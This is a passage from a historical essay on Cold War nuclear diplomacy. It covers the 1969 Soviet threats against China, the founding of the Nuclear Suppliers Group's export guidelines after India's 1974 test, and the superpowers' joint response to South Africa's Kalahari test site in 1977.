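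Zhou asked Kosygin about the rumours of an attack. He said that China had few nuclear weapons, as Moscow knew, and that China's government was fully occupied at home. He also warned that if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and "would fight to the bitter end". Kosygin said that his country had no interest in a war. But when Chinese leaders later reviewed the minutes, they noticed that he had never ruled out a nuclear strike.

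In *Kosygin's Mission to Peking*, a memorandum of 23 September, Kissinger admitted to Nixon that American officials knew almost nothing about the conversation. In an attached analysis, the CIA concluded that Moscow had probably asked for the meeting. It suggested that Kosygin wanted to calm the conflict while warning Beijing to expect a strong reaction to further trouble on the border.

Five days after the meeting, the *London Evening News* published an article by Victor Louis, a Soviet citizen with close KGB connections. He wrote that Soviet nuclear weapons were aimed at China's nuclear facilities and that if Moscow attacked the test site at Lop Nur, "the world would only learn about it afterwards". He added that he saw no preparations for war in Moscow. Beijing moved elite troops north and sped up the building of air-raid shelters.

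China also continued its nuclear programme. It carried out its first underground test on 22 September according to the State Department, or 23 September according to Gerson, and tested a thermonuclear device on 29 September. It usually publicised its tests but waited until October to announce these two. Chinese leaders had little faith in their nuclear weapons as a deterrent. The CIA thought China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles, all of which a first strike might destroy. Chinese leaders relied instead on the threat of a long ground war, and kept reminding Moscow that 700 million Chinese would fight.

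On 26 September Kosygin proposed formal negotiations, and Zhou suggested that they begin in Beijing on 20 October. The agreement to talk made some Chinese leaders more afraid, because they suspected Moscow would use the negotiations as cover for a surprise attack. They first expected the attack on 1 October, China's National Day. When nothing happened, they decided it would come with the Soviet delegation's aircraft. Mao left for Wuhan, and other leaders scattered to different cities or sheltered in the hills west of Beijing.

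On 18 October the defence minister, Lin Biao, ordered the army to disperse its heavy weapons and the missile forces to prepare for launch. Lin had not obtained Mao's approval for the alert, though he insisted that only Mao could authorise a launch. His order covered a type of missile not yet in service. According to Gerson, this is the only time China has put its nuclear forces on full alert. The Soviet aircraft landed without incident, and talks opened on 20 October.

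Beijing had dropped its demand that Moscow first admit the treaties were unequal, and CIA analysts wrote in November that Beijing had "flinched" under Soviet military pressure. Moscow got negotiations, but the two countries took decades to settle the border. The threats did not make China give up any part of its nuclear programme.

### Did Moscow intend to attack?

No available evidence shows that the Soviet leadership came close to ordering a nuclear strike. The most vivid claim that the leadership debated a strike comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who defected in 1978. He wrote in his memoirs that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use huge nuclear weapons to "once and for all get rid of the Chinese threat". Another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, reportedly objected that a massive attack would mean world war, while a few bombs could hardly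 destroy a country as large as China.

Shevchenko's testimony is hard to interpret. He portrays himself in his memoirs as a moderate, but according to an American record from September 1969, he told a US diplomat that the Chinese were wrong to doubt that Moscow would use "larger-than-tactical nuclear weapons". He may have softened his old opinions in the memoirs. He may also have been repeating an official threat in 1969, in which case his words are further evidence of an organised campaign to frighten Beijing.

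Soviet military movements are also hard to interpret. In late August American intelligence noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which can mean aircraft are being readied for an attack. Kissinger later said this was at least "a brutal warning in an intensified war of nerves". A government would have taken such steps whether it was preparing to attack or only wanted its threats to be believed.

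Moscow's diplomacy suggests that its threats were meant to push Beijing into negotiating. From March it repeatedly proposed talks, and it stepped up its threats when Beijing stalled. The French foreign minister, Maurice Schumann, told Nixon in September that the Soviets were trying to "scare China stiff" so that it would negotiate. American intelligence reached much the same view in 1971. Soviet planners also had good reasons not to attack. They could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, China could rebuild its plants, and a Chinese invasion could cut the Trans-Siberian Railway.

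Gerson concludes that Moscow was coercing Beijing, but allows that Moscow may have thought more seriously about a conventional strike on the nuclear plants. Burr leaves open whether Davydov was helping to intimidate China, testing American reactions to real plans, or both. The evidence for coercion is stronger, but it does not show what Moscow would have done if China had kept refusing to talk. A friendlier answer from Washington might have made a strike look less risky to Moscow.

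### The claim that Washington threatened nuclear war

In 2010 the Chinese historian Liu Chenshan claimed that an American nuclear threat had saved China. HNN's *USSR planned nuclear attack on China in 1969, claims Chinese historian*, an excerpt from a British newspaper report, summarises his account. He says Soviet diplomats told Washington of a planned nuclear strike and asked it to stay neutral, but Washington threatened to launch nuclear missiles at 130 Soviet cities if Moscow went ahead, and Moscow backed down. In Liu's own article, which Gerson quotes, Kissinger delivers the warning to Dobrynin and says Nixon has signed a secret order to prepare the American attack.

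The first part has some basis, since Davydov did ask how Washington would react. The American documents contradict the rest. On 29 September Kissinger was still asking Nixon to let diplomats "deplore" the reports of a strike, which would be odd if he had already threatened nuclear war. In November he told colleagues that simply supporting China "would be practically to declare war on the USSR", which he wanted to avoid. A contingency paper did recommend raising the readiness of American forces if the Soviet Union attacked China with nuclear weapons, but Gerson found no other mention of American nuclear forces in these discussions. Liu also credits the threat with bringing the two sides into talks, though Moscow had been asking for talks since March.

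Liu's story is very probably false. Kissinger and Dobrynin did meet privately, so the lack of a written record does not prove that nobody spoke such words. But for the story to be true, Nixon would have had to risk American cities for a government that the United States did not recognise, in the middle of an unpopular war, while his own staff planned for neutrality.

### The secret American alert of October 1969

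In a secret nuclear alert from 13 to 30 October 1969, the Pentagon raised the readiness of bombers, warships and other forces around the world. In the last days, B-52s flew with nuclear weapons on board. The orders to commanders called for actions that the Soviets would notice but not find threatening, and did not state the alert's purpose.

Burr and Kimball (2015) argue in *Nixon Wanted the "Other Side" to Think He and Kissinger "Might be Crazy"* that Nixon was signalling to Moscow about Vietnam. He had warned North Vietnam of "measures of great consequence and force" if it made no concessions by 1 November. In October he postponed a plan to bomb and mine North Vietnam and ordered the alert instead. He hoped that Soviet leaders would fear what he might do next and press Hanoi to make concessions.

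Others have read the alert as a warning to Moscow not to attack China. The timing fits, since the alert began the week Chinese leaders were leaving Beijing and was under way when Lin put China's missiles on alert. The Pentagon told its commanders to prepare for "a possible confrontation with the USSR", which could have arisen over China as easily as over Vietnam.

The documents better support Vietnam as the reason for the October operation. Kissinger wanted to show that the United States was ready for anything "on or about 1 November", the deadline Nixon had given Hanoi. A summer plan for attacking North Vietnam had already included a nuclear alert, and during the October operation an American destroyer shadowed a Soviet merchant ship bound for the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong. Moscow and Beijing had also agreed to negotiate by mid-October. Nixon may have seen a warning about China as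 a useful side effect, but the planning papers that Burr and Kimball describe don't mention one.

They have found no sign in Soviet memoirs that Moscow noticed the alert, and it changed neither Soviet policy on Vietnam nor Hanoi's position in the peace talks. If Nixon meant it as a message about China, there is no evidence that the Soviets understood it that way either.

### How the question brought Washington and Beijing closer

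Moscow and Washington had each refused to help the other against China, but for different reasons. Khrushchev refused in 1963, when China was still a Soviet ally and helping would have meant betraying it. Nixon's administration had no such obligation in 1969, when the United States had no diplomatic relations with China and China was arming North Vietnam. It refused because a Soviet victory would have strengthened the United States' main rival.

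The case shows that asking a rival to act jointly against a third country can push the rival towards that country. By asking about a strike, Moscow showed how much it feared China, and so how useful China might be to the United States. The question also gave Washington a reason to reassure Beijing, since Chinese leaders might otherwise have believed the superpowers were plotting against them. In the same weeks, Rogers and Gromyko were discussing a joint ceremony to ratify the NPT. The two governments could agree on rules for countries without nuclear weapons while disagreeing about whether China should lose its own.

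The American move towards China was already under way when Davydov had lunch with Stearman. Weeks earlier, Nixon had asked Pakistan's leader, Yahya Khan, to pass a friendly message to Beijing. But the Soviet soundings made the approach seem more urgent in Washington and more welcome in Beijing. Zhou told the French ambassador he had noticed that the United States was not trying to worsen the Sino-Soviet quarrel.

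In October Nixon decided to withdraw the American destroyers that patrolled the strait between Taiwan and the mainland, and Kissinger told Beijing through Pakistan. On 19 December the Pakistani ambassador told Kissinger that China had responded directly by releasing two Americans whose yacht had strayed into its waters. In July 1971 Kissinger flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing to meet Zhou.

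## Joint limits on nuclear exports after India's test, 1974–1978

On 18 May 1974 India set off an underground nuclear device, which it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The plutonium came from CIRUS, a Canadian research reactor. Canada had attached no safeguards to it, partly because the two governments agreed the deal before the IAEA existed (Stewart, *Finally a functional regime*, 2025). The United States had supplied the heavy water, which allowed the reactor to run on natural uranium. A month after the test Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too. The exchange appears in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

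Moscow had learned much the same lesson from China in the 1950s. Bidgood, who draws this parallel, finds that Soviet–American cooperation on non-proliferation became more routine and extensive after the Indian test. Export controls, unlike a finished treaty, needed continuing contact because each new reactor sale could raise the same questions. The two governments held ambassador-level talks every six months from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s, according to Potter (2009), and kept cooperating even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

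### The first trigger list

Article III of the NPT required safeguards on nuclear exports but did not list the goods it covered. In 1971 a group of exporting countries that had joined the treaty, or expected to, began meeting confidentially in Vienna to draw up a list. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired the group, which became known as the Zangger Committee. It called the list a "trigger list" because selling anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. The buyer also has to promise not to use the item in a nuclear explosive, and to impose the same conditions if it resells the item.

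The members agreed on the list by 1972 but did not publish it until August 1974. *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar, 2019) attributes the delay to Moscow's slowness to take part.

The list had two large gaps. It covered materials and equipment but not technology, such as the know-how for an enrichment plant. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the NPT and so did not join the committee. American officials feared that other exporters would ignore the list if France could undercut them by selling the same goods without safeguards.

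### Moscow first, then Paris

According to War on the Rocks, Kissinger worried that the United States would look like "everyone's maiden aunt" if it pushed for stricter rules, and his staff suggested securing Moscow's support first. In August 1974 he told them that he did not want the country to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote". He said that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States, so others should share the work. He chose a discreet meeting of the leading exporters over a large public conference.

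In October the State Department sent Moscow a proposal under which exporters would require buyers to accept safeguards and promise not to make nuclear explosives. Exporters would also show "special restraints" in selling technology for enrichment or for reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel, and might set stricter terms for sales to unstable regions. American officials did not know how the Soviets would feel about being the only communist government among American allies, so they planned to say that Soviet allies could join later. By December Moscow, Britain and Canada had accepted. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll observed that Soviet export policy was at least as restrictive as American policy in every area.

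Persuading France took longer. French diplomats feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, or finding themselves isolated inside it. West Germany would attend only if France did, and American officials expected Japan to take the same view. In April 1975 Kissinger therefore accepted the French foreign minister's terms that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. The last condition protected a French company's recent contract to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan.

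The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met in London on 23 April 1975. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, written to Kissinger, reported that the seven agreed on most conditions of sale but differed considerably over enrichment and reprocessing. West Germany generally backed France, and the other governments would not accept stricter terms than France would. The group became known as the London Suppliers Group, or London Club, and later as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

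### The guidelines

The seven completed their guidelines in November 1975. Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia joined in 1976, and Switzerland in 1977. Each government adopted the guidelines as its own export policy rather than as a treaty, and any change needed unanimous consent. The members initially kept the guidelines secret, but leaks to the press and complaints from developing countries led them to agree in September 1977 to let the IAEA publish them.

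The text is in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). The trigger list builds on Zangger's and sets thresholds for some goods. It covers any reactor that can make more than 100 grams of plutonium a year, for example, and more than 30 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite to one country in a year. The main rules for sales to non-nuclear states are:

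- **Use and protection.** The buyer promises not to make any nuclear explosive, accepts IAEA safeguards on what it imports and guards it against theft.
- **Copies.** A country that imports an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant must also accept safeguards on plants of the same type that it builds itself. For at least twenty years, suppliers presume that any such plant uses the imported technology.
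- **Enrichment.** The buyer may not use an imported plant to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent.
- **Resale.** The next buyer must accept the same conditions.
- **Sensitive plants.** Suppliers "should exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, and should encourage buyers to accept multinational participation in them.

The rule on copies partly closed the gap that the Zangger Committee had left on technology. The rule on sensitive plants was much weaker, since a government could sell a reprocessing plant and still say it had shown restraint. In January 1976, *Memorandum From David Elliott and John Marcum* told the White House that the guidelines would not prevent a sale like the one West Germany had just made to Brazil.

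### Moscow with Washington, against Bonn and Paris

At the London meetings Moscow regularly sided with the governments that wanted strict rules. Bidgood finds that it joined forces with Washington more often than France, West Germany or Japan did. Potter (1988), in *Emerging Nuclear Suppliers*, reports that an American or Soviet delegate who could not attend a meeting sometimes gave the other superpower his proxy. But in a 1976 conversation with British officials, summarised in Nonproarchive's *Pages 4-5 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023), Soviet delegates doubted that some American proposals were practical.

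Commercial interests explain much of this line-up. The Soviet Union was not yet a major nuclear exporter, so strict rules threatened few of its sales. France and West Germany were expanding their nuclear exports fast, helped by the 1973 oil price shock, which had made nuclear power more attractive. Sarkar reports that between the late 1960s and the late 1970s, France's share of nuclear plants exported to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 to 18 per cent, and West Germany's from 7.5 to 20 per cent.

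Both governments suspected that Washington was using non-proliferation to protect its own sales. American policy had also given them a reason to develop the sensitive technologies. In July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing long-term contracts to enrich uranium, a service West European reactors depended on. It did so for commercial reasons, but its customers began to doubt that the United States was a reliable supplier.

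### West Germany's sale to Brazil

In May 1975 West Germany ratified the NPT. About a month later it signed a nuclear agreement, known as the "deal of the century", with Brazil, which had refused to join the treaty. Brazil was to receive power reactors, a reprocessing plant and the West German jet-nozzle process for enriching uranium. The deal would give Brazil both routes to fissile material, separating plutonium and enriching uranium.

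Washington had worried about the deal's loose safeguards since early 1975 and tried in private talks to change West Germany's position. A British embassy document in Nonproarchive's *Page 11 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023) summarises a report on the London Club by the Soviet news agency TASS, which also expressed concern about the sale. But the two superpowers did not press Brazil together. Stewart finds that Washington hesitated to invite Brazil into the suppliers' group partly because it did not want to expose its talks with Brazil to the Soviets. Washington regarded South America as its sphere of influence.

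West Germany kept the contract. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, his foreign minister, and the ministries for research and economic affairs all favoured nuclear exports. Protesters were occupying reactor sites at home, which made foreign orders more important to West German firms. Sarkar argues that Washington had few inducements to offer Bonn, and that the number of companies and ministries involved made any bargain harder to enforce. In December 1976 a senior West German official still insisted that the agreement could not change, but conceded that "something had to be done" to meet President-elect Jimmy Carter's concerns.

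Brazil's government kept trying to master enrichment and reprocessing. Dunlap finds that by 1995 Brazil and its rival Argentina had ended their early-stage weapons programmes and accepted full safeguards, after nuclear cooperation that began while both were under military rule. This change owed more to diplomacy between the two countries than to the London guidelines.

### France's plants for South Korea and Pakistan

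South Korea wanted a reprocessing plant from France and reactors from Canada, including a research reactor of the NRX type, on which CIRUS was based. Under Canadian pressure it ratified the NPT in the spring of 1975, but it kept negotiating for the French plant, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). That June its president, Park Chung Hee, said publicly that South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection.

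Washington pressed Seoul to give up the plant, and concern about it held up Canada's reactor sale until 1976. France did not object to the American pressure, but it wanted South Korea to be the one to cancel. The French government would then owe its own industry no compensation, and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing would not appear to have given in to the Americans. Seoul depended on the United States for its defence, which gave it a powerful reason to yield, and it cancelled in January 1976. At about the same time, Elliott and Marcum reported that France itself seemed to have decided against the sale, so the French may have welcomed a reason to drop it. South Korea formally suspended its weapons programme that December.

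Pakistan was harder to persuade. In December 1974 its atomic energy commission had signed the contract for a French reprocessing plant. In September 1975 France told Washington that it would not cancel the contract, but would not oppose American efforts to talk Pakistan out of it. Giscard wanted tighter controls, while his prime minister, Jacques Chirac, and the French Atomic Energy Commission wanted the business.

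The United States offered France favours in return for restraint in its nuclear exports. In May 1976 Kissinger advised President Gerald Ford to make an exception to American policy and let an American company sell France a supercomputer for its nuclear weapons programme. He argued that the sale could make France more cooperative about exports, such as reprocessing plants, that could help other countries build nuclear weapons.

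In August Kissinger visited both Pakistan and France to argue against the sale. Chirac publicly refused to discuss it with the Americans. Indian diplomats thought Kissinger had objected so publicly that Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, could not back down without humiliation. Chirac resigned later that month, which strengthened Giscard's position. Giscard set up a council to supervise the atomic energy commission's exports, and France declared that it would authorise no new sales of reprocessing plants. According to Stewart, France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it would cancel the contract.

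Sarkar argues that the United States had more success with France than with West Germany because of these bargains and because the French state controlled its nuclear industry. In all three cases, the United States and its allies applied the decisive pressure. The Soviet Union helped write the common rules, but the United States had the leverage over the sellers and South Korea.

### Safeguards on everything a buyer owned

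In the 1970s, the group did not settle its biggest dispute, which was over whether buyers had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. Canada wanted suppliers to sell only to countries that did, a condition it called "full-scope safeguards". The guidelines instead tied safeguards to the exported goods, so a country could put an imported reactor under inspection and build another of a different design without inspection.

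France told the September 1975 meeting that the Canadian rule was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on countries that, like France, had not signed the treaty. British officials believed that four of the seven governments favoured the rule and that two others would accept it if France did. The first American proposal had contained much the same idea, but Kissinger stayed out of the argument to keep France in the group.

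Carter took office in January 1977 and reversed that policy. At the April meeting, Britain and the Soviet Union jointly proposed full-scope safeguards. Most delegations supported the proposal but France did not, according to a summary in Nonproarchive's *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023). According to the National Security Archive's account, West Germany was also opposed. France talked of leaving the group, saying it had achieved its objectives.

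Carter's officials were by then more interested in a new international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, which they hoped would turn other countries against reprocessing. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted the suppliers' group to keep meeting, but it stopped after September 1977. When Moscow sent the guidelines to the IAEA in January 1978, it attached a declaration that safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities were "a necessary condition" for preventing misuse. Poland and Czechoslovakia went further and said they would supply only countries that accepted such safeguards. In March the United States wrote a similar condition into its export law.

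The full group did not meet again until March 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. France was then preparing to join the NPT, and in 1992 the members adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. They later made an exception for India, whose test had led to the group's creation. Potter describes Washington and Moscow as bullying reluctant members into agreeing to the exception.

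### Delay, cost and warning

George Vest, the American official who led much of the negotiation, wrote that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology itself. Pakistan soon proved him right. While Washington was trying to block the French plant, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was using centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company, to build a uranium programme. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

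Khan's buyers avoided the trigger list by ordering parts with ordinary industrial uses, such as inverters, which control the frequency of an electricity supply. Elevators use inverters, but high-frequency models can also run centrifuges. Britain noticed Pakistan's interest in them as early as 1976 and worked out from the orders what kind of plant Pakistan was building. Export monitoring thus gave Britain a warning, but the government could not act on it quickly. The suppliers' group had not agreed on any controls for such "grey area" goods, and a British trade official feared that new controls would damage legitimate business.

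Britain finally decided to restrict inverters in late 1978, and then had to ask other manufacturing countries one by one to do the same. It did not approach Moscow. British officials feared that the Soviets might exploit the matter politically, and their main aim in Pakistan was to keep the country from moving closer to the Soviet Union.

Losing the French plant deprived Pakistan of an easier path to plutonium, and searching for parts not covered by export controls took time and money. Nobody can say how much this delayed the bomb. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Cleary reviews the Brazilian, South Korean and Pakistani cases and concludes that optimism about America's ability to dissuade other countries is misplaced. That judgement fits Brazil and Pakistan better than South Korea, where the United States could threaten something the country needed more than a reprocessing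 plant.

Strict suppliers could also lose customers to countries outside the group. In 1980 Moscow was insisting on tough safeguards for a shipment of heavy water to India, and the talks dragged on. An Indian official told Potter that the centrepiece of China's display at an industrial exhibition in Delhi at the time was a large porcelain urn, said to contain a ton of heavy water.

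## The South African test site, August 1977

The London suppliers' rules did little to constrain South Africa. The country had some of the world's largest uranium reserves, and its scientists had built an enrichment plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, which the IAEA did not inspect. *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) recounts that American analysts thought the plant used a variation of the jet-nozzle process that West Germany was selling to Brazil. If South Africa decided to build a bomb, other governments would have to find out in time and persuade it to stop.

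On 6 August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing to test a nuclear weapon in the Kalahari Desert. Seventeen days later President Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to test one.

Neither superpower was South Africa's patron. A white minority governed the country under apartheid, a system of racial segregation that had isolated South Africa from much of the world. Moscow had no diplomatic relations with Pretoria and supported the Cuban troops who had been arriving in neighbouring Angola since 1975. Washington's relations with Pretoria were poor. In the spring of 1977, Vice President Walter Mondale met the South African prime minister, John Vorster, and then said publicly that every citizen should have the right to vote.

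The superpowers were also on bad terms. They backed opposite sides in the Horn of Africa, and Carter had angered Moscow by criticising its treatment of dissidents.

### Two shafts in the desert

The site was at Vastrap, a military base in the Kalahari south of the border with Botswana. South African engineers had drilled two shafts there, each more than 700 feet (about 215 metres) deep, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *South African Nuclear Program* (2018). In an underground test, engineers lower a bomb to the bottom of a shaft and plug the shaft above it. If the shaft is deep enough, the rock contains the blast and the radioactive debris. The Limited Test Ban Treaty allows tests of this kind.

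American analysts had to rely on satellite photographs. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory's *South Africa* (1977), a secret study completed in September, describes what they thought these showed. A tower probably stood over one hole, behind a square screen and two newer fences. A drilling rig stood at the other. A plastic bubble seemed to cover a concrete pad, which might have been for recording instruments. The site also had a support camp with an airfield.

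The Livermore analysts estimated that the hole under the tower was 120 to 150 metres deep and could contain an explosion of up to 3.5 kilotons, and that the one at the rig was 77.5 metres deep and could contain up to 0.5 kilotons. They considered these yields too small for a useful first test. Either their depth estimates were too low or the South Africans had not finished drilling. Their figures fit a rule that a hole twice as deep can contain an explosion eight times as large. By that rule, a 700-foot (213-metre) shaft could contain about ten kilotons.

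South Africa had no bomb to put in the shafts, but the photographs could not show that. Vorster had approved a weapons programme in 1974, and by 1977 his scientists had a crude gun-type device, which fires one piece of HEU into another to start the chain reaction. But Valindaba produced its first HEU only in 1978. Historians therefore believe South Africa was planning a "dry run", a trial of the device and the test equipment without the HEU core, which would have caused no nuclear explosion.

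American officials did not know this. The Livermore analysts thought South Africa might have obtained fissile material from Valindaba, another country or a secret reactor.

### Brezhnev's message and the TASS accusation

In his message to Carter of 6 August, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev reported that South Africa was completing a nuclear weapon and had built an underground site to test it, but he did not explain how the Soviet Union knew. He asked the United States and other governments to make "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear state from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023).

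Brezhnev sent similar warnings to Britain, France and West Germany. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*, an excerpt from a British newspaper report, describes his letter of 8 August to the British prime minister, James Callaghan. Brezhnev said the matter was of "very great importance", cited only "available information", and asked Britain to press Pretoria to cancel the programme.

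Also on 8 August, the Soviet news agency TASS published the allegation in reports that accused the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa to develop the bomb. The accused included governments that Moscow had just privately asked for help.

In a memorandum to Carter that day, Christopher (1977), the acting secretary of state, wrote that the United States had no evidence of a test site "in the Kalahari, as the Soviets alleged, or elsewhere". But he saw some grounds for concern. Valindaba could make enough HEU for a small weapons programme. According to a December 1976 report, South African scientists were also running "criticality" experiments next to the plant, bringing fissile material close to a chain reaction. Such work could be either weapons-related or civilian.

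On 10 August Warren Christopher sent the White House a draft answer to Brezhnev, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (Christopher 1977), which proposed asking Moscow for the "geographic coordinates, size, configuration, and exact nature of the facility". The United States would probably have used these details to aim its satellites. That same day the South African government assured Washington that its nuclear programme was entirely peaceful. American officials were not reassured, since India had used the same phrase about its 1974 explosion.

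### American confirmation and a plan

Within days, American satellite photographs supported the Soviet claim that South Africa had built an underground test site. On 13 August, Philip Farley, a State Department official, told Christopher in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977) that the claim was probably correct. Farley could not tell whether a test was close, but he wanted the United States to act at once, partly because a UN-sponsored conference against apartheid would open in Lagos, Nigeria, on 22 August. If Washington hesitated, other governments might take the issue to the UN Security Council, and the United States would lose control of it.

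Farley recommended a series of steps:

- **A warning.** On Monday 15 August the American ambassador, William Bowdler, would tell the South African foreign minister, Pik Botha, that a nuclear explosion would damage every part of the two countries' relations, even if Pretoria called it peaceful.
- **An inspection.** The United States would ask to send experts to the site, preferably together with France.
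- **A threat.** If South Africa refused, the United States would end all nuclear cooperation with it.
- **Dismantlement.** If the inspectors found a test site, South Africa would have to take it apart, promise never to test, accept safeguards on all its nuclear plants and start joining the NPT.

Farley thought South Africa would agree to an inspection only if the site had some other purpose. He therefore suggested letting Pretoria refuse inspectors but dismantle the site without admitting what it was for. He also wanted officials to speak to Israel to make sure it did not associate itself with South Africa on the matter.

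France had the most influence because a French consortium was to build South Africa's first two power reactors. In a letter on 14 August, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asked the French foreign minister, Louis de Guiringaud, to join in requesting an inspection (State Department, *South African Nuclear Test Issue*, 1977). Vance argued that other countries would hold the United States and France responsible as South Africa's main suppliers, and would judge from the case whether suppliers could work together. He suggested including Canada or the IAEA, since neither had a commercial interest that might cast doubt on the findings.

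Vance also said that the United States would tell the Soviets it took their warning very seriously, and would ask them to avoid for a week anything that might hinder efforts to stop a test.

Carter wrote to Brezhnev on 15 August that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet report. The next day, in a toast to the visiting Yugoslav leader, Brezhnev said that Carter's recent speech on relations with the Soviet Union contained statements that sounded positive. White House officials pointed out the timing to the *New York Times*, whose story appears in NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*.

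### The week of pressure on Pretoria

On 17 August Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on non-proliferation, explained the American evidence to the secretary-general of the French foreign ministry. They talked almost entirely about South Africa and touched briefly on Soviet motives, according to the State Department's *Discussions With GOF on Possible South African Nuclear Test* (1977). The next day France asked Pretoria to state clearly that it would not acquire the "means of proceeding with nuclear explosions", according to the French embassy in South Africa's *Unofficial Translation of French Aide-Memoire* (1977). If Pretoria refused, it risked losing French cooperation in several fields.

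Britain was more cautious. British diplomats planned to tell the South Africans that the Soviet allegation was serious "if true", without mentioning any evidence. The State Department objected in a cable to London on 20 August, also titled *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977). The department argued that Britain had received the American analysis of the photographs and so had evidence of its own, and that the French had already cited American evidence in Pretoria.

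Bowdler passed on Carter's warning that a nuclear explosion would have "most serious consequences" for relations between the two countries. *Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha* (1977), dated 19 August, set out why the United States suspected South Africa of developing nuclear weapons. South African officials denied it. A British Foreign Office paper, summarised in *Pages 28-31 from FCO 452131* (2023), describes one such denial at a stormy meeting.

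By then Washington had lowered its demands. It had wanted American experts to inspect the site by 21 August, the day before the Lagos conference. But on 19 August Vance decided not to press the South Africans so hard on this point that they became immovable. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts* (1977), he instructed Bowdler to tell them that the United States would for now "take South Africa's word". In return it wanted three assurances, which it could make public if necessary:

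1. South Africa did not have nuclear explosives and did not intend to develop them, for peaceful or any other purposes.
2. The Kalahari site was not for testing nuclear explosives.
3. There would be no nuclear explosive test of any kind in South Africa.

Vance added that South Africa could best end the affair by announcing that it would join the NPT and accept safeguards on all its nuclear plants. An inspection team was ready to fly if Pretoria invited one, but even then Bowdler was to insist on the three assurances.

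The State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), a cable to the American embassy in Tokyo, describes Pretoria's first response as "interim partial assurances". By 22 August Pretoria had accepted all three. Carter announced them at a press conference the next day, while American delegates publicised them in Lagos. He also called on South Africa to put its nuclear programme under international safeguards, as the South African Embassy in the US (1977) reported home.

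Vorster responded in a speech in Cape Town on 24 August. According to The Press (1977), he complained that South Africa had offered other countries its enrichment process for peaceful use and "we were ignored", and that the same countries now suddenly accused it of wanting to explode a bomb. But he did not withdraw the promise. On 26 August the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) sent the three assurances to its embassies, with a copy of his speech.

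A few days later the finance minister, Owen Horwood, said that South Africa was entitled to use its nuclear capacity for non-peaceful purposes. Botha immediately repeated that the assurances stood. Horwood then said he had only meant to protest against foreign interference, NZPA-Reuter reported in *S.A. faces red after nuclear warning*.

### "Too much to ask"

Some American officials thought the assurances were not enough. On 22 August Nye, Harrop and Kreisberg of the State Department submitted a draft memorandum to Carter that argued for going further (*South African Nuclear Issue*, 1977). They warned that the United States was becoming the "unilateral guarantor" of a country that could still set off a nuclear explosion at very short notice.

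The three officials did not think the NPT alone would solve the problem. Safeguards apply to declared nuclear material, and South Africa had declared none in the Kalahari, so inspectors would have had no reason to go there. A new member also had about eighteen months to bring its safeguards into force, during which Valindaba could make a significant quantity of HEU. The officials expected critics to accuse Washington of complicity once it emerged that the United States had confirmed the Soviet report and then settled for promises. Other governments might also conclude that they could build their own test sites if they did not use them. The officials wanted South Africa to dismantle the site or open it to international inspection, join the NPT early and quickly accept safeguards at Valindaba.

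On the same day Carter received intelligence that cast doubt on how much pressure could achieve. *Information Items* (Brzezinski, 1977) summarised an assessment that the intelligence agencies had completed on 18 August. The agencies believed that South Africa intended to develop a weapon and eventually test it. They thought Vorster was in no hurry, and might delay if he saw signs of a major change in American policy or thought a test would harm sensitive negotiations, such as those over Namibia, which South Africa controlled. But they could foresee no credible Western threat that would stop a test once the South African leaders had decided on one.

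The agencies based this assessment on the mistaken assumption that South Africa could carry out a nuclear test within weeks and without foreign help. They were more accurate about the leaders' determination to have a bomb.

The Livermore analysts also criticised the demand for inspection. They thought American officials were copying their approach to Taiwan, where the United States had recently stopped reprocessing work, and were assuming that any country would submit to inspection and dismantlement if Washington insisted. The analysts called this "simply not true". Taiwan relied on the United States for its defence, as South Korea did when it gave up its French reprocessing plant, but South Africa had no American protection to lose.

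Washington could threaten to end nuclear cooperation, but could carry out that threat only once. Nye and his colleagues noted that this cooperation gave the United States its grounds for making such intrusive requests. Carter also needed Vorster's help in negotiating an end to white minority rule in neighbouring Rhodesia.

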